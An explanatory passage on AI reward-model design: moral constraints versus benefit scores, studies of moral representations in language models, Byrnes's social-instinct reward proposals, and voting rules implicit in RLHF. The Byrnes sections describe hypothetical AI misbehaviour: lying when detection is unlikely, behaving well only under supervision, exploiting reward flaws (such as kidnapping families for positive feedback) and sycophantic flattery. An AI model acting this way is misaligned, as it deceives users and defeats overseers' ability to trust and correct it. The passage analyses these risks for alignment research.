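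If the designer made a rule to ignore risks of one in 1,000 or less, it could allow each of the charity's appeals but forbid the campaign as a whole. For example, if the charity sends 1,000 separate appeals, each with a risk of exactly one in 1,000, the chance of at least one betrayal is 63%.

A limit on expected harm also violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for constrained objectives in general. Suppose the charity accepts a risk of up to 1%.

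| Option | Expected number of people housed | Risk of betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Careful appeal | 1 | 0% |
| Revealing appeal | 11 | 2% |
| Coin toss between the careful appeal and no appeal | 0.5 | 0% |
| Coin toss between the revealing appeal and no appeal | 5.5 | 1% |

The careful appeal ranks above the revealing one because the revealing one exceeds the limit. But a coin toss between the revealing appeal and doing nothing ranks above a coin toss between the careful appeal and doing nothing. The order reverses even though the coin toss only adds the same chance of doing nothing to each option.

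A defender of absolute rules could reply that the rule forbids knowingly betraying someone, but not every act that might expose her. This seems the most plausible way to keep the rule, and it matches how people usually talk about promises and secrets. A reward model would then have to judge what the chatbot knew and how careful it was, as well as what happened.

### Keeping separate scores

Developers can also train separate scorers for benefit and wrongdoing and leave open how to combine them. They can then see when an appeal is beneficial but wrong, and change how they combine the scores without collecting new labels. But two scores don't always determine a choice. If one appeal helps more people and another wrongs nobody, someone still has to choose a weight, a limit or an order of priority.

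Single-score reward models can differ greatly in how well they represent what benefits someone and what is wrong. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested this by freezing a reward model and training a small classifier to recover labels for six qualities, including helpfulness and harmlessness, from the model's internal representation of an answer. With one reward model, the classifier identified helpful answers 71.7% of the time but harmless ones only 54.5% of the time, little better than chance. With another, the figures were 71.1% and 90.9%. Testing only for helpfulness would have missed this difference.

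### Do language models keep moral good apart from other kinds?

Using two scorers helps only if they measure different things, and developers usually build both on language models. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether such models separate moral value from grammatical and economic value. They wrote sentences describing 17 acts, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. For the economic test, they added an irrelevant object to each sentence, such as a $25 or $7,500 watch.

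People's moral and grammatical ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05). The correlation was much higher in several open models, reaching 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for the larger Gemma 3 27B. When rating grammar from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about using retirement savings to fund clean water.

Moral value distorted the grammar ratings, but grammar barely affected the moral ratings. Cho and colleagues considered whether the models were reacting to unusual text, since immoral acts and grammatical errors might both be rare in the training data. When they used versions matched for how predictable they were to the model, the correlation in Qwen2.5 7B was still 0.40. The number of parameters did not predict this confusion, but the closed models they tested did not show it for grammar.

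In some closed models, ratings of economic value did correlate with moral ratings. GPT-5.4 nano's economic ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with its moral ratings and 0.60 with the objects' real prices. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 0.73 and 0.24. The economic result is harder to interpret, because the researchers asked models to rate the economic value of the whole sentence. A model might reasonably rate a kidney donation as worth more than the watch on the nurse's wrist. The researchers used shop prices as the standard and did not ask people to make the same judgement.

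Cho and colleagues also found the overlap in the models' internal activity, and they report that suppressing the direction in that activity associated with morality corrected the confusion.

### Is there separate machinery for moral judgement?

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for the components that produce moral verdicts in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They focused on attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. In each model, they identified ten heads that changed its answer to prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally".

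Such a head might respond to moral content, to any judgement of conduct or just to the word "morally". To tell these apart, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differed by only a word or two. One phrase was better than the other by a moral standard, or by another standard such as prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence. A further set of pairs didn't involve anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed. The researchers showed every pair with and without the word "morally".

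They copied each head's output from one version of a pair into the other and measured how far the answer moved. With the word "morally", the ten heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs involving other standards, a ratio of 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Removing the heads eliminated 37–39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable behaviour in 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, compared with 1–3% for ten heads chosen at random.

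The same heads were active when something good or bad happened to a person and nobody was to blame. The models therefore seem to use much of the same machinery to judge what benefits someone and what is wrong.

The models can still tell the two standards apart, but the distinction has only a small influence on their verdicts. When Liga and colleagues asked which standard a pair involved, the models' answers matched the annotators' 81–92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the internal direction that carried this information weakened moral preferences by 2–11%, and other preferences by less or not at all.

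*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports more evidence of something specific to morality. Reblitz-Richardson trained simple classifiers to detect six moral themes, including care, fairness and loyalty, and compared the internal directions they used. Their average similarity was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. He acknowledges that this similarity might reflect emotional intensity. He also did not compare moral themes with etiquette or prudence, so his result is compatible with a general system for judging conduct.

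### Moral verdicts that change with the narrator's mood

If emotional tone influences moral verdicts, a scorer could approve of a wrong because someone describes it cheerfully. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested seven models by adding an unexplained feeling to descriptions of the same act. For example, they made two versions of a neutral description of buying a purebred puppy, one beginning "Feeling joy" and the other "Feeling remorse".

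Positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's acceptability ratings by an average of 1.21 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. The shifts were much smaller for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. Remorse made acts seem more acceptable, although it is a negative emotion. A narrator's feelings can be morally relevant, since remorse may show that someone recognises a wrong. But Saim and Jiang report that people's ratings did not show the same systematic shifts.

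Their most worrying result came from groups of four claims that differed by only a few words. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. The researchers gave all four claims in a group the same emotion. A shared emotion is a poor reason to reverse the claims' order, but in up to 20% of cases it made the unreasonable claims score higher on average than the reasonable ones.

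### What a scorer might inherit

The effect of these errors in a reward model built on such a language model depends on how training uses the score. Ordinary RLHF uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so a cheerful tone that raises all those scores equally does no harm, but a reversal does because it changes which answer scores higher.

A cost model with a fixed zero can judge every answer unacceptable, but it is more vulnerable than a comparison to errors that shift all scores equally. Such a shift, which would cancel out in a comparison, can move an answer across the fixed boundary. Suppose a developer accepts anything rated at least 4 out of 7 for moral acceptability. If cheerful wording adds 1.21 points, an act that would have scored 3.4 passes with 4.61.

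Entanglement can also make developers who use separate scores count moral disapproval twice, once in the moral score and once in the rating of how well an answer is written. For example, a clear, accurate account of a massacre might lose points for both clarity and morality, although describing a massacre isn't wrong.

None of this proves that reward models will make these errors. A model can use the same machinery to judge benefit and wrongdoing and still reach different verdicts. Cho, Liga and Saim and their colleagues tested language models, not reward models trained on separate labels for benefit and wrongdoing. Such training might make the two judgements more distinct. Most of the clearest failures were also in fairly small open models.

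Cho and colleagues' design could be adapted to test whether one score can represent both benefit and wrongdoing. Researchers would need cases in which the two vary independently, such as a theft that makes the thief's life better and an honest confession that makes it worse. They could then check whether a reward model's two scores were more closely correlated than people's ratings of benefit and wrongdoing in the same cases.

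## Could an AI's reward be modelled on human social emotions?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, studies what makes people care about one another and asks whether an AI's reward could work in a similar way. Labels, principles and rubrics, by contrast, record moral judgements that people have already made. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he notes that the reward function is a tiny part of an AI's code but has an enormous influence on what the AI learns to do. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and swapping the signs would have trained it to lose.

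Byrnes thinks the human brain shows that a reward function can produce compassion, at least sometimes. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, acquires a person's knowledge over their lifetime. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits. These make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and in his view they also include drives behind compassion, friendship and spite. These drives produce rewards, and people come to want whatever has brought those rewards before. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, though Byrnes thinks much of the dispute is about how broadly to define the term.

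### Why the reward would have to read thoughts

Suppose a developer programs a 10-point deduction from an AI's reward for each lie. The program can deduct the points only when someone detects the lie, so the penalty is for getting caught. If a lie gains the AI 2 points and 10% of lies are detected, each lie adds 1 point on average. Lying raises the AI's average reward whenever the chance of detection is below 20%.

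*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on what an agent outwardly does or on the state of the world. Byrnes says that almost every reward in the technical literature is of this kind, with a few exceptions such as bonuses for curiosity. The simulated moods that Wang and colleagues used to train a chatbot were also behaviourist, because the simulator reacted only to the chatbot's replies. Byrnes predicts that such rewards will eventually produce AI that behaves well under supervision while looking for chances to misbehave. The arithmetic shows that the incentive exists, but whether a system learns to follow it depends on how often its lies go undetected in training and what it learns from the lies that are caught.

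Byrnes explains the alternative with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers him a button that would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens, too far away ever to affect him, and in return his spouse would get a bubble tea. No one would ever know. He would refuse, because thinking about the aliens would feel as bad as stubbing his toe. An AI with a behaviourist reward would lose nothing by pressing the button. It would lose reward only if the reward depended on what the AI believes has happened to the aliens.

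### From another person's pain to a reward

It is hard to see how genes could build such a reward. People learn the concept of a colleague called Zoe, and of Zoe being hurt, as patterns of activity in the cortex, and the steering part of the brain has no built-in way to interpret those patterns. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) suggests how the brain might get round this. If Zoe traps her hand in a door, the process in someone watching would go roughly as follows.

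1. Crude detectors in the brainstem respond to Zoe's face, voice or movements and signal that there is another person to attend to.
2. That signal draws the observer's attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from the observer's own bodily sensations.
3. The observer's concepts of feelings, which normally track the observer's own body, settle on whatever fits Zoe, so the concept of pain becomes active.
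4. A predictor, which has learned from the observer's own past feelings, turns that concept into a displeasure signal that the steering part can read.
5. Because this signal arrives together with the one from step 1, the steering part treats the displeasure as Zoe's. If Zoe is a friend, it issues a negative reward.

Helping Zoe brings relief from the negative reward, so the observer learns to want to help.

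The predictor in step 4 has to stop learning whenever the observer is attending to someone else. Otherwise it would learn that Zoe's injuries don't hurt the observer and stop responding to them. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally in systems that learn to predict their own rewards. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*, because brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta.

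Other predictors learn to recognise the thought of a person, even when that person is absent. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates this with a spider. Believing that a spider is nearby feels bad, so people stay nervous even if they close their eyes. Believing that a distant friend is suffering can be unpleasant in the same way.

The size of the reward depends on who the other person is and how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes draws this as a circuit, but a simplified equation would be

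$$r = a \times f \times p$$

where $p$ is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and $a$ is the observer's arousal at that moment, which is higher when the encounter seems important. Suppose Zoe's pain counts as −8. If she is a friend ($f=1$) and the observer is moderately aroused ($a=0.5$), the reward is −4. If the observer barely notices her ($a=0.05$), it is −0.4. If she is an enemy ($f=-1$) and $a$ is 0.5, it is +4, and the observer enjoys her pain.

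Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the brief reading of another person's feelings. He calls the particular circuit for compassion and spite speculative, and nobody has yet found the neurons that would set $f$. He cites experiments in which rats freed trapped companions only if they felt friendly towards them. The results fit the theory, but he concedes that rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

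### Approval as a reward

The circuit responds especially strongly to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. The observer therefore often senses how Zoe feels while she is thinking about the observer, and learns to want her to feel good about them. Byrnes ends up with four kinds of reward.

| | The other person is not thinking about the observer | The other person is thinking about the observer |
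|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: wanting them to be happy | Approval: wanting them to think well of the observer |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: wanting them to suffer | Provocation: wanting to pick a fight |

*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) traces much of human morality to the approval reward. This reward leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire, which is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Because thoughts can trigger rewards, imagining an admired person's approval is also faintly pleasant. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, and he identifies the resulting feeling with pride. Someone can therefore feel good about returning a lost wallet that nobody saw them find.

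Pride matters to Byrnes's proposal because it rewards an act while the person is doing it. Someone who wants to impress a friend tomorrow might do so by deceiving the friend, but pride in one's honesty gives no such reason to deceive. Approval can also restrain sympathy. On Byrnes's account, sympathy alone would favour slipping an effective antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, but the desire for approval usually outweighs it. Neither reward is a moral constraint, though, since strong enough sympathy could still override the shame.

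It is doubtful that approval explains this much. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* also argues that approval and disapproval have spread norms since early in human history by acting as reinforcement and punishment. But *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival theory that the mind has dedicated machinery for learning norms, obeying them and punishing people who break them. If that is right, an AI with only sympathy and approval would lack part of what makes people moral.

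A reader of Byrnes's post objected that punishing a liar wins approval only if people already take punishment as a sign that someone values honesty, so approval can't explain how punishment began. Byrnes replied that it could begin with ordinary conflicts, such as when one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi and their parents will buy only one. People would learn from such quarrels that anger shows what someone dislikes, and could then use anger to display their values. He admits he has not worked out every step.

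### What is still unsolved

Byrnes says that no one knows what the right reward function is. His *Reward Function Design* compares two opposite ways that even a good one could fail, and he has no neat solution. If an AI keeps adjusting its motives to fit the reward, it will eventually exploit the reward's mistakes, for example by kidnapping people's families to make them give positive feedback. Pausing the adjustment would help, as it does for the predictor in step 4, but the AI's motives would then depend on what it happened to experience before the pause and on how it extended those motives to new situations.

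He also doesn't know how strong each drive should be. Human drives vary in strength, and he thinks people at either extreme of almost any drive end up with serious psychological problems. Finding the right settings for an AI would take trial and error, but tests could mislead, because an AI might care about other AIs and be indifferent to people. He told a reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that he did not mean to present approval rewards as a plan that would definitely work.

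The case in these posts rests on argument, everyday experience and existing neuroscience, with no trained agent to show that the idea works. The theory is also hard to test on people. When a reader suggested experiments on stage fright, Byrnes answered that he could explain either result. If anxious speakers looked at the audience's eyes more, the eye contact might be causing the fear, and if they looked less, they might be avoiding eye contact. He is right that such an experiment would settle little, but the same flexibility makes the theory's fit with everyday life weak evidence for it. He puts more hope in mapping the brain's wiring and tracing the relevant neurons in animals.

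### Are emotions themselves reward functions?

The forum post *Emotions = Reward Functions* points out that emotions and reward functions both evaluate how good a situation is, direct attention and determine what an agent learns to value. If researchers wrote each human emotion as a reward function, they could give agents different combinations and see which agents behaved like people. The post sketches some of these functions, such as a reward for surprise that grows with the agent's prediction error, and says they still need testing.

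Affective neuroscience, the study of the brain systems behind emotion, supports part of this. Mammals have innate circuits for behaviour such as attack, care and play, and Jaak Panksepp, who founded the field, grouped the emotional systems into seven. But an emotion is not the same as a reward. Wanting and liking can occur separately, as Robinson and Berridge argue, so a single number can't represent both. Byrnes warns that everyday emotion words never match brainstem signals exactly. For instance, he used to treat envy as a social instinct, but now thinks it is the same frustration people feel when a shortage leaves them without their usual juice at lunch.

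### Would human sympathy be good enough?

Human sympathy favours some people over others. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that empathy is a poor moral guide and that people should rely on a more impartial "rational compassion". Byrnes agrees that someone moved by one person's distress may neglect everyone else, or comfort that person in a way that leaves them worse off later. An AI driven by sympathy could therefore give the man with the distant partner the same false reassurance as one trained on his ratings.

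Byrnes disagrees with Bloom about where compassion comes from. He thinks a principle such as preventing the suffering of all sentient beings appeals to people largely because sympathy makes the idea feel good. Reasoning can then extend their concern to people they will never meet. This explains how a sympathetic agent could become impartial, but many sympathetic people never do.

Sympathy also gives people a motive to ignore suffering. Another person's suffering feels bad, so they can get relief by thinking about something else, deciding that the person is an enemy or persuading themselves that things aren't so bad. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention, and suggests that pride, anxiety and love all help people do so. In an AI, this kind of avoidance would be a new form of overoptimisation. A reward based on the AI's thoughts could teach it to avoid the thoughts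 that are penalised, just as a behaviourist reward can teach it to avoid getting caught.

A designer could try to improve on the human version by fixing $f$ at 1 and holding $a$ constant, which would remove spite and favouritism from the equation. But human social life may depend on the human settings in ways nobody understands, and the more a designer changes, the less the human brain counts as evidence that the design would work.

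The approval reward could make an AI flatter people, as deployed chatbots already do. Byrnes accepts that the wish for approval can lead to lying, sugar-coating and sycophancy. His account of pride offers a partial answer, because an agent that admired honest people would be ashamed to flatter a user, even one who enjoyed it. But this depends on whom the AI admires, and an AI trained mainly on users' reactions would probably still learn to flatter them.

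Some people seem to have little sympathy or desire for approval. Byrnes thinks this is true of many of the people popular culture calls sociopaths, and that some of them still seek dominance because a separate drive produces it. Their existence supports his view that intelligence alone doesn't make anyone kind. It also shows how much depends on how the social drives are set, because someone can have a brain built on the same general plan and not care about others.

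The proposal also assumes agents that learn mostly from reward and keep learning throughout their lives, whereas today's language models first learn by imitating enormous amounts of human text. Byrnes believes such agents will be much harder to make safe than language models. One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* replied that reinforcement learning is playing a growing part in language models, so the choice of reward matters for them too. Byrnes expects his argument about behaviourist rewards to apply to language models if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning.

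To give a language model a sympathy reward, developers would have to read its internal activity during training to tell whether it believed someone was suffering. The experiments by Liga and colleagues suggest this would be difficult, because the components they found in language models responded to misfortune and wrongdoing alike.

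## Whose feelings and whose moral judgements should count?

Human sympathy gives some people more weight than others, and so does the usual way of fitting a reward model. When labellers disagree, training combines their choices into one score per answer, which amounts to holding a vote under a rule that developers rarely choose deliberately.

Suppose many people ask a chatbot for advice after a break-up. Answer A opens with a joke about the former partner, which cheers 60% of them up slightly (+1) and hurts the other 40% badly (−5). Answer B has no joke and leaves everyone at 0. If people always pick the answer that is better for them, 60% of the labels favour A, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A about 0.41 higher. But A's average benefit is

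$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-5) = -1.4$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the optimal policy tells the joke 98% of the time.

The labels would be the same if each of the 40% lost only 1 point from the joke, but A's average would then be +0.2, making it the better answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons there are. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little time but may take away poorer students' chance of affording college.

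The two orders match if disagreement affects every answer in the same random way. People's mistakes can also help the orders match. If each person chose with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for their own gain or loss, those with 1 point at stake would often pick B, and A's share would fall to 44%. But a person who stood to lose 500 points would still count for hardly more than one who stood to lose 5.

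### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof, which assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score. When the model fits the data best, the share of comparisons it predicts each answer will win equals the share that answer actually wins. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores rank the answers by their actual shares.

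The result can therefore depend on which other answers the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds answer C, a clumsy paraphrase of B that everyone rates at −1.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0 |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1 |

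B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. That is the better outcome here, but it depends on an accident of sampling. Language models produce many near-duplicates, so such accidents are likely. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, though the developer still has to decide what counts as similar.

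Many developers replace the labels for each pair of answers with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so this routine data-cleaning step puts it back in first place. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out more generally that a training objective works as a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

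Borda counts also reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like the joke pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win. Paid labellers have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

### Recording the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. In the simplest version, the model predicts an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and developers fit it to the labels using

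$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the table, everyone prefers B to C, but only 60% prefer A to either of them. The model can fit this pattern by giving A a wide spread. A developer who ranked answers by a low percentile of their scores would then choose B. The estimated average would still be higher for A, because a 60% share always makes $\mu_A$ larger than $\mu_B$. The method can therefore warn that people disagree about A, but it can't reveal that A does more harm than good.

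The researchers tested the method on data in which some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but the model's training data didn't identify which kind each label was. The answers' text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness labels alone, 77% with the harmlessness labels alone and 53% with both, so the method had detected the conflict between the two kinds of label. The researchers also used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A second version of the model ranked the harmful answer above the safe one 32.1% of the time when it compared their average scores, and 13.4% of the time when it compared the first percentile of their scores. It judged helpfulness equally well with both measures.

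This conflict came from two sets of instructions, so the test is weaker evidence about disagreements between people with different values. Ranking answers by a low percentile also gives whoever dislikes an answer most something close to a veto. On a question such as abortion, where any clear answer offends someone, this ranking would probably favour vague answers.

Developers can also ask each person to make more than one comparison. With only one per person, they can't tell whether people are indifferent between two answers or evenly split. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under some assumptions, to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. The developer can then choose how to combine their interests. For example, if one answer gives everyone 2 points of benefit and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1,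 the averages are equal, but multiplying the two groups' benefits favours the more equal answer, by 4 to 3.

### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. Social choice theorists state axioms, the conditions that a fair rule for combining preferences should meet, and check which rules meet them.

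Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, examine two axioms for rules that combine people's preferences into one ranking of answers. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the rule produces that ranking whenever the reward model can represent it. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry training can violate both axioms with a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

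A linear reward model can overrule a unanimous preference because it has to fit every comparison with the same weights. Suppose everyone prefers one apology to another because of a small difference in wording. If other comparisons push the weight on that feature the other way, the model may rank the two apologies wrongly in order to fit the rest better. The linear case is a simplification, since real reward models usually adjust their features too, but Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends this result to more complex models.

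Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that a linear scorer can put there and picks the one that wins the most head-to-head majority votes. It never reverses a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that developers could run on real data and that violates the two axioms less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model does.

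Meeting these axioms does not protect the 40% whom the joke hurts. The majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, so pairwise majority consistency requires A to come first. A developer who cares about how much people gain or lose needs evidence of how strong their preferences are, which no rule can infer from majorities alone.

Majority preferences can also be circular, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. One response is to train a policy that picks among the three answers at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative beats the policy on average. This seems reasonable for jokes but is harder to defend for moral advice, because the chatbot might tell one user that an act is wrong and the next that it is fine.

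### A reward model for each person

A developer could avoid the vote by giving each person the answer that suits them. If the 60% got A and the 40% got B, the average benefit would be +0.6, higher than if everyone got the same answer. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes a reward model that infers a hidden variable for each user and uses it to score answers.

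Such a model has to predict accurately what people prefer. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six reward models and language-model judges. Its 288 user profiles combined 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, with 16 sets of style preferences. A full profile had about 200 statements about values, such as how important God is in the user's life, and four about style, such as whether the user likes a warm tone. Given a profile, each model picked which of two answers the user would prefer.

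The best model was right 42% of the time without a profile and about 75% of the time with the full profile. With only the relevant facts, accuracy exceeded 99%, though the test included only conversations that a strong model had judged perfectly when given those facts. The main difficulty was therefore finding the few relevant facts among 200. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, all six models chose the answer that matched style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points.

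An accuracy of 75% might not be enough for the joke. If the model misjudged a quarter of each group, the average benefit would be

$$0.6 \times 0.75 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.25 \times (-5) = -0.05$$

which is slightly worse than giving everyone B. The calculation is only illustrative, since Ghate and colleagues used synthetic answers and models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. A more lasting problem is that a developer would have to store people's religious and political views, which someone could use to manipulate them.

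### Is it acceptable to personalise morality?

Personalisation suits disagreements of taste. If one person wants jokes and another doesn't, both can have what they want without harming each other. It suits moral disagreements less well, because these are often about what one person owes another. If a man thinks husbands may secretly read their wives' messages, a reward model fitted to his values would reward helping him do it, even though this would harm his wife.

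A pluralist, who thinks an AI should respect a range of moral outlooks, can reply that well-informed people disagree about abortion, religion and what children owe their parents. A company that trains its AI to give one answer imposes it on millions of people who never agreed to it. A reward model also favours some values when it has no profile of the user's own. Without one, the models that Ghate and colleagues tested favoured answers that treated God as unimportant and showed little national pride, so religious users would get a worse service by default. Some apparent moral disagreement also reflects different circumstances. For example, taking in an elderly parent is a more pressing duty where there are no pensions.

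A universalist thinks some moral standards apply to everyone, whatever they believe. On this view, the wife's claim to privacy doesn't depend on her husband's opinion of it. If a chatbot adopted each user's standards, the people who cared least about others would get the most help in harming them. Personalised morality would also fail users who want to know whether they are mistaken. If a man asks whether he treated his sister unfairly, a chatbot that applies his own standard can't help him find out whether that standard is wrong.

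The universalist seems right about acts that harm someone who hasn't agreed to them, and the pluralist seems right about choices that mainly affect the person making them. A developer could therefore personalise tone and goals but keep common limits on how users may treat other people. This settles the case of the husband but not the case of abortion, because people disagree about whether abortion wrongs anyone else. Even if that question has a right answer, as the universalist can insist, a developer still needs a way to find it.

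### Asking for the reasons behind a judgement

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to reduce such conflicts by asking people why they hold their positions. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three prompts, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and discussed with GPT-4 what a chatbot should take into account in its reply.

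GPT-4 asked participants about choices they had made and what they had focused on, then summarised their answers on a "values card". One card on abortion was about helping the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Another was about helping her find people with more life experience to talk to. A single reply could follow both cards, whereas slogans for and against abortion contradict each other.

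Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second for that type of situation. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 links. They identified the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. It ranks a value highly when people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values. The researchers left about 4% of conflicts open and let the model decide.

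Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the result was fair even if their own value did not come top. Some values from women who had sought advice about abortion rose to the top, although nobody had designated these women as experts. A vote that counted everyone equally might have lost their knowledge.

The high approval is encouraging, but participants gave it at the end of a session that typically lasted 15 minutes, so it is also a kind of momentary approval. A more serious weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The votes may partly reflect how persuasive its stories were, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that its biases could affect the result. Telling some participants the same story in reverse would help check for this. The researchers did not train a model on the graph and left that to later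 work.

### When the developer is unsure which moral theory is right

A developer could also treat the moral theories as the voters. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) gives each theory a weight equal to its credence, or how likely the developer thinks it is to be correct. The paper also considers letting the theories vote strategically, but this sometimes ignored how much was at stake under a theory, or missed a compromise acceptable to all of them.

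They also propose variance voting, which first rescales each theory's scores so that no theory wins merely by using bigger numbers. For a single choice, the rule picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_i c_i\,\frac{Q_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, $Q_i(a)$ is the theory's score for the action, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and spread of its scores.

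Suppose the housing charity's chatbot can reveal the client's secret, disguise her details or leave her out. The developer has 60% credence in a utilitarian theory and 40% in a duty-based one.

| | Utilitarian score | Duty score | Combined after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal her secret | 10 | −100 | −0.01 |
| Disguise her details | 8 | −10 | 0.51 |
| Leave her out | 0 | 0 | −0.51 |

Following only the more likely theory would mean revealing the secret, whereas variance voting picks the compromise. If someone multiplied the duty scores by ten, adding up the scores without rescaling them would favour leaving her out, but variance voting would still pick the compromise.

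Variance voting also satisfies a Pareto condition, so an option that every theory prefers will win. But Ecoffet and Lehman show that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the others wins, much as answer C did. Like any weighted sum, variance voting can't represent an absolute prohibition, and somebody still has to set the credences.

### People who never rate the conversation

None of these voting rules specifies who gets a vote. Suppose a chatbot helps 100 users write manipulative messages to their partners. Each user gains 1 point and each partner loses 3, while honest messages would leave everyone at 0. All 100 users prefer the manipulative messages. The average benefit is +1 among the users and −1 across all 200 people. If only the users vote, Pareto optimality would require a reward model to rank the manipulative messages higher, because the condition covers only the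 people who vote.

Many ordinary conversations affect someone else in this way. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the person waiting for an apology never rated the chatbot that made the apology less likely. Harm to the public is even harder to notice. If fake reviews earn a café owner £500 and lead 2,000 customers to waste 50p each, the customers lose £1,000 between them, but none loses enough to investigate. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a political campaign whose AI faithfully follows instructions to win votes and, under pressure from rivals, produces propaganda so persuasive that it damages public debate.

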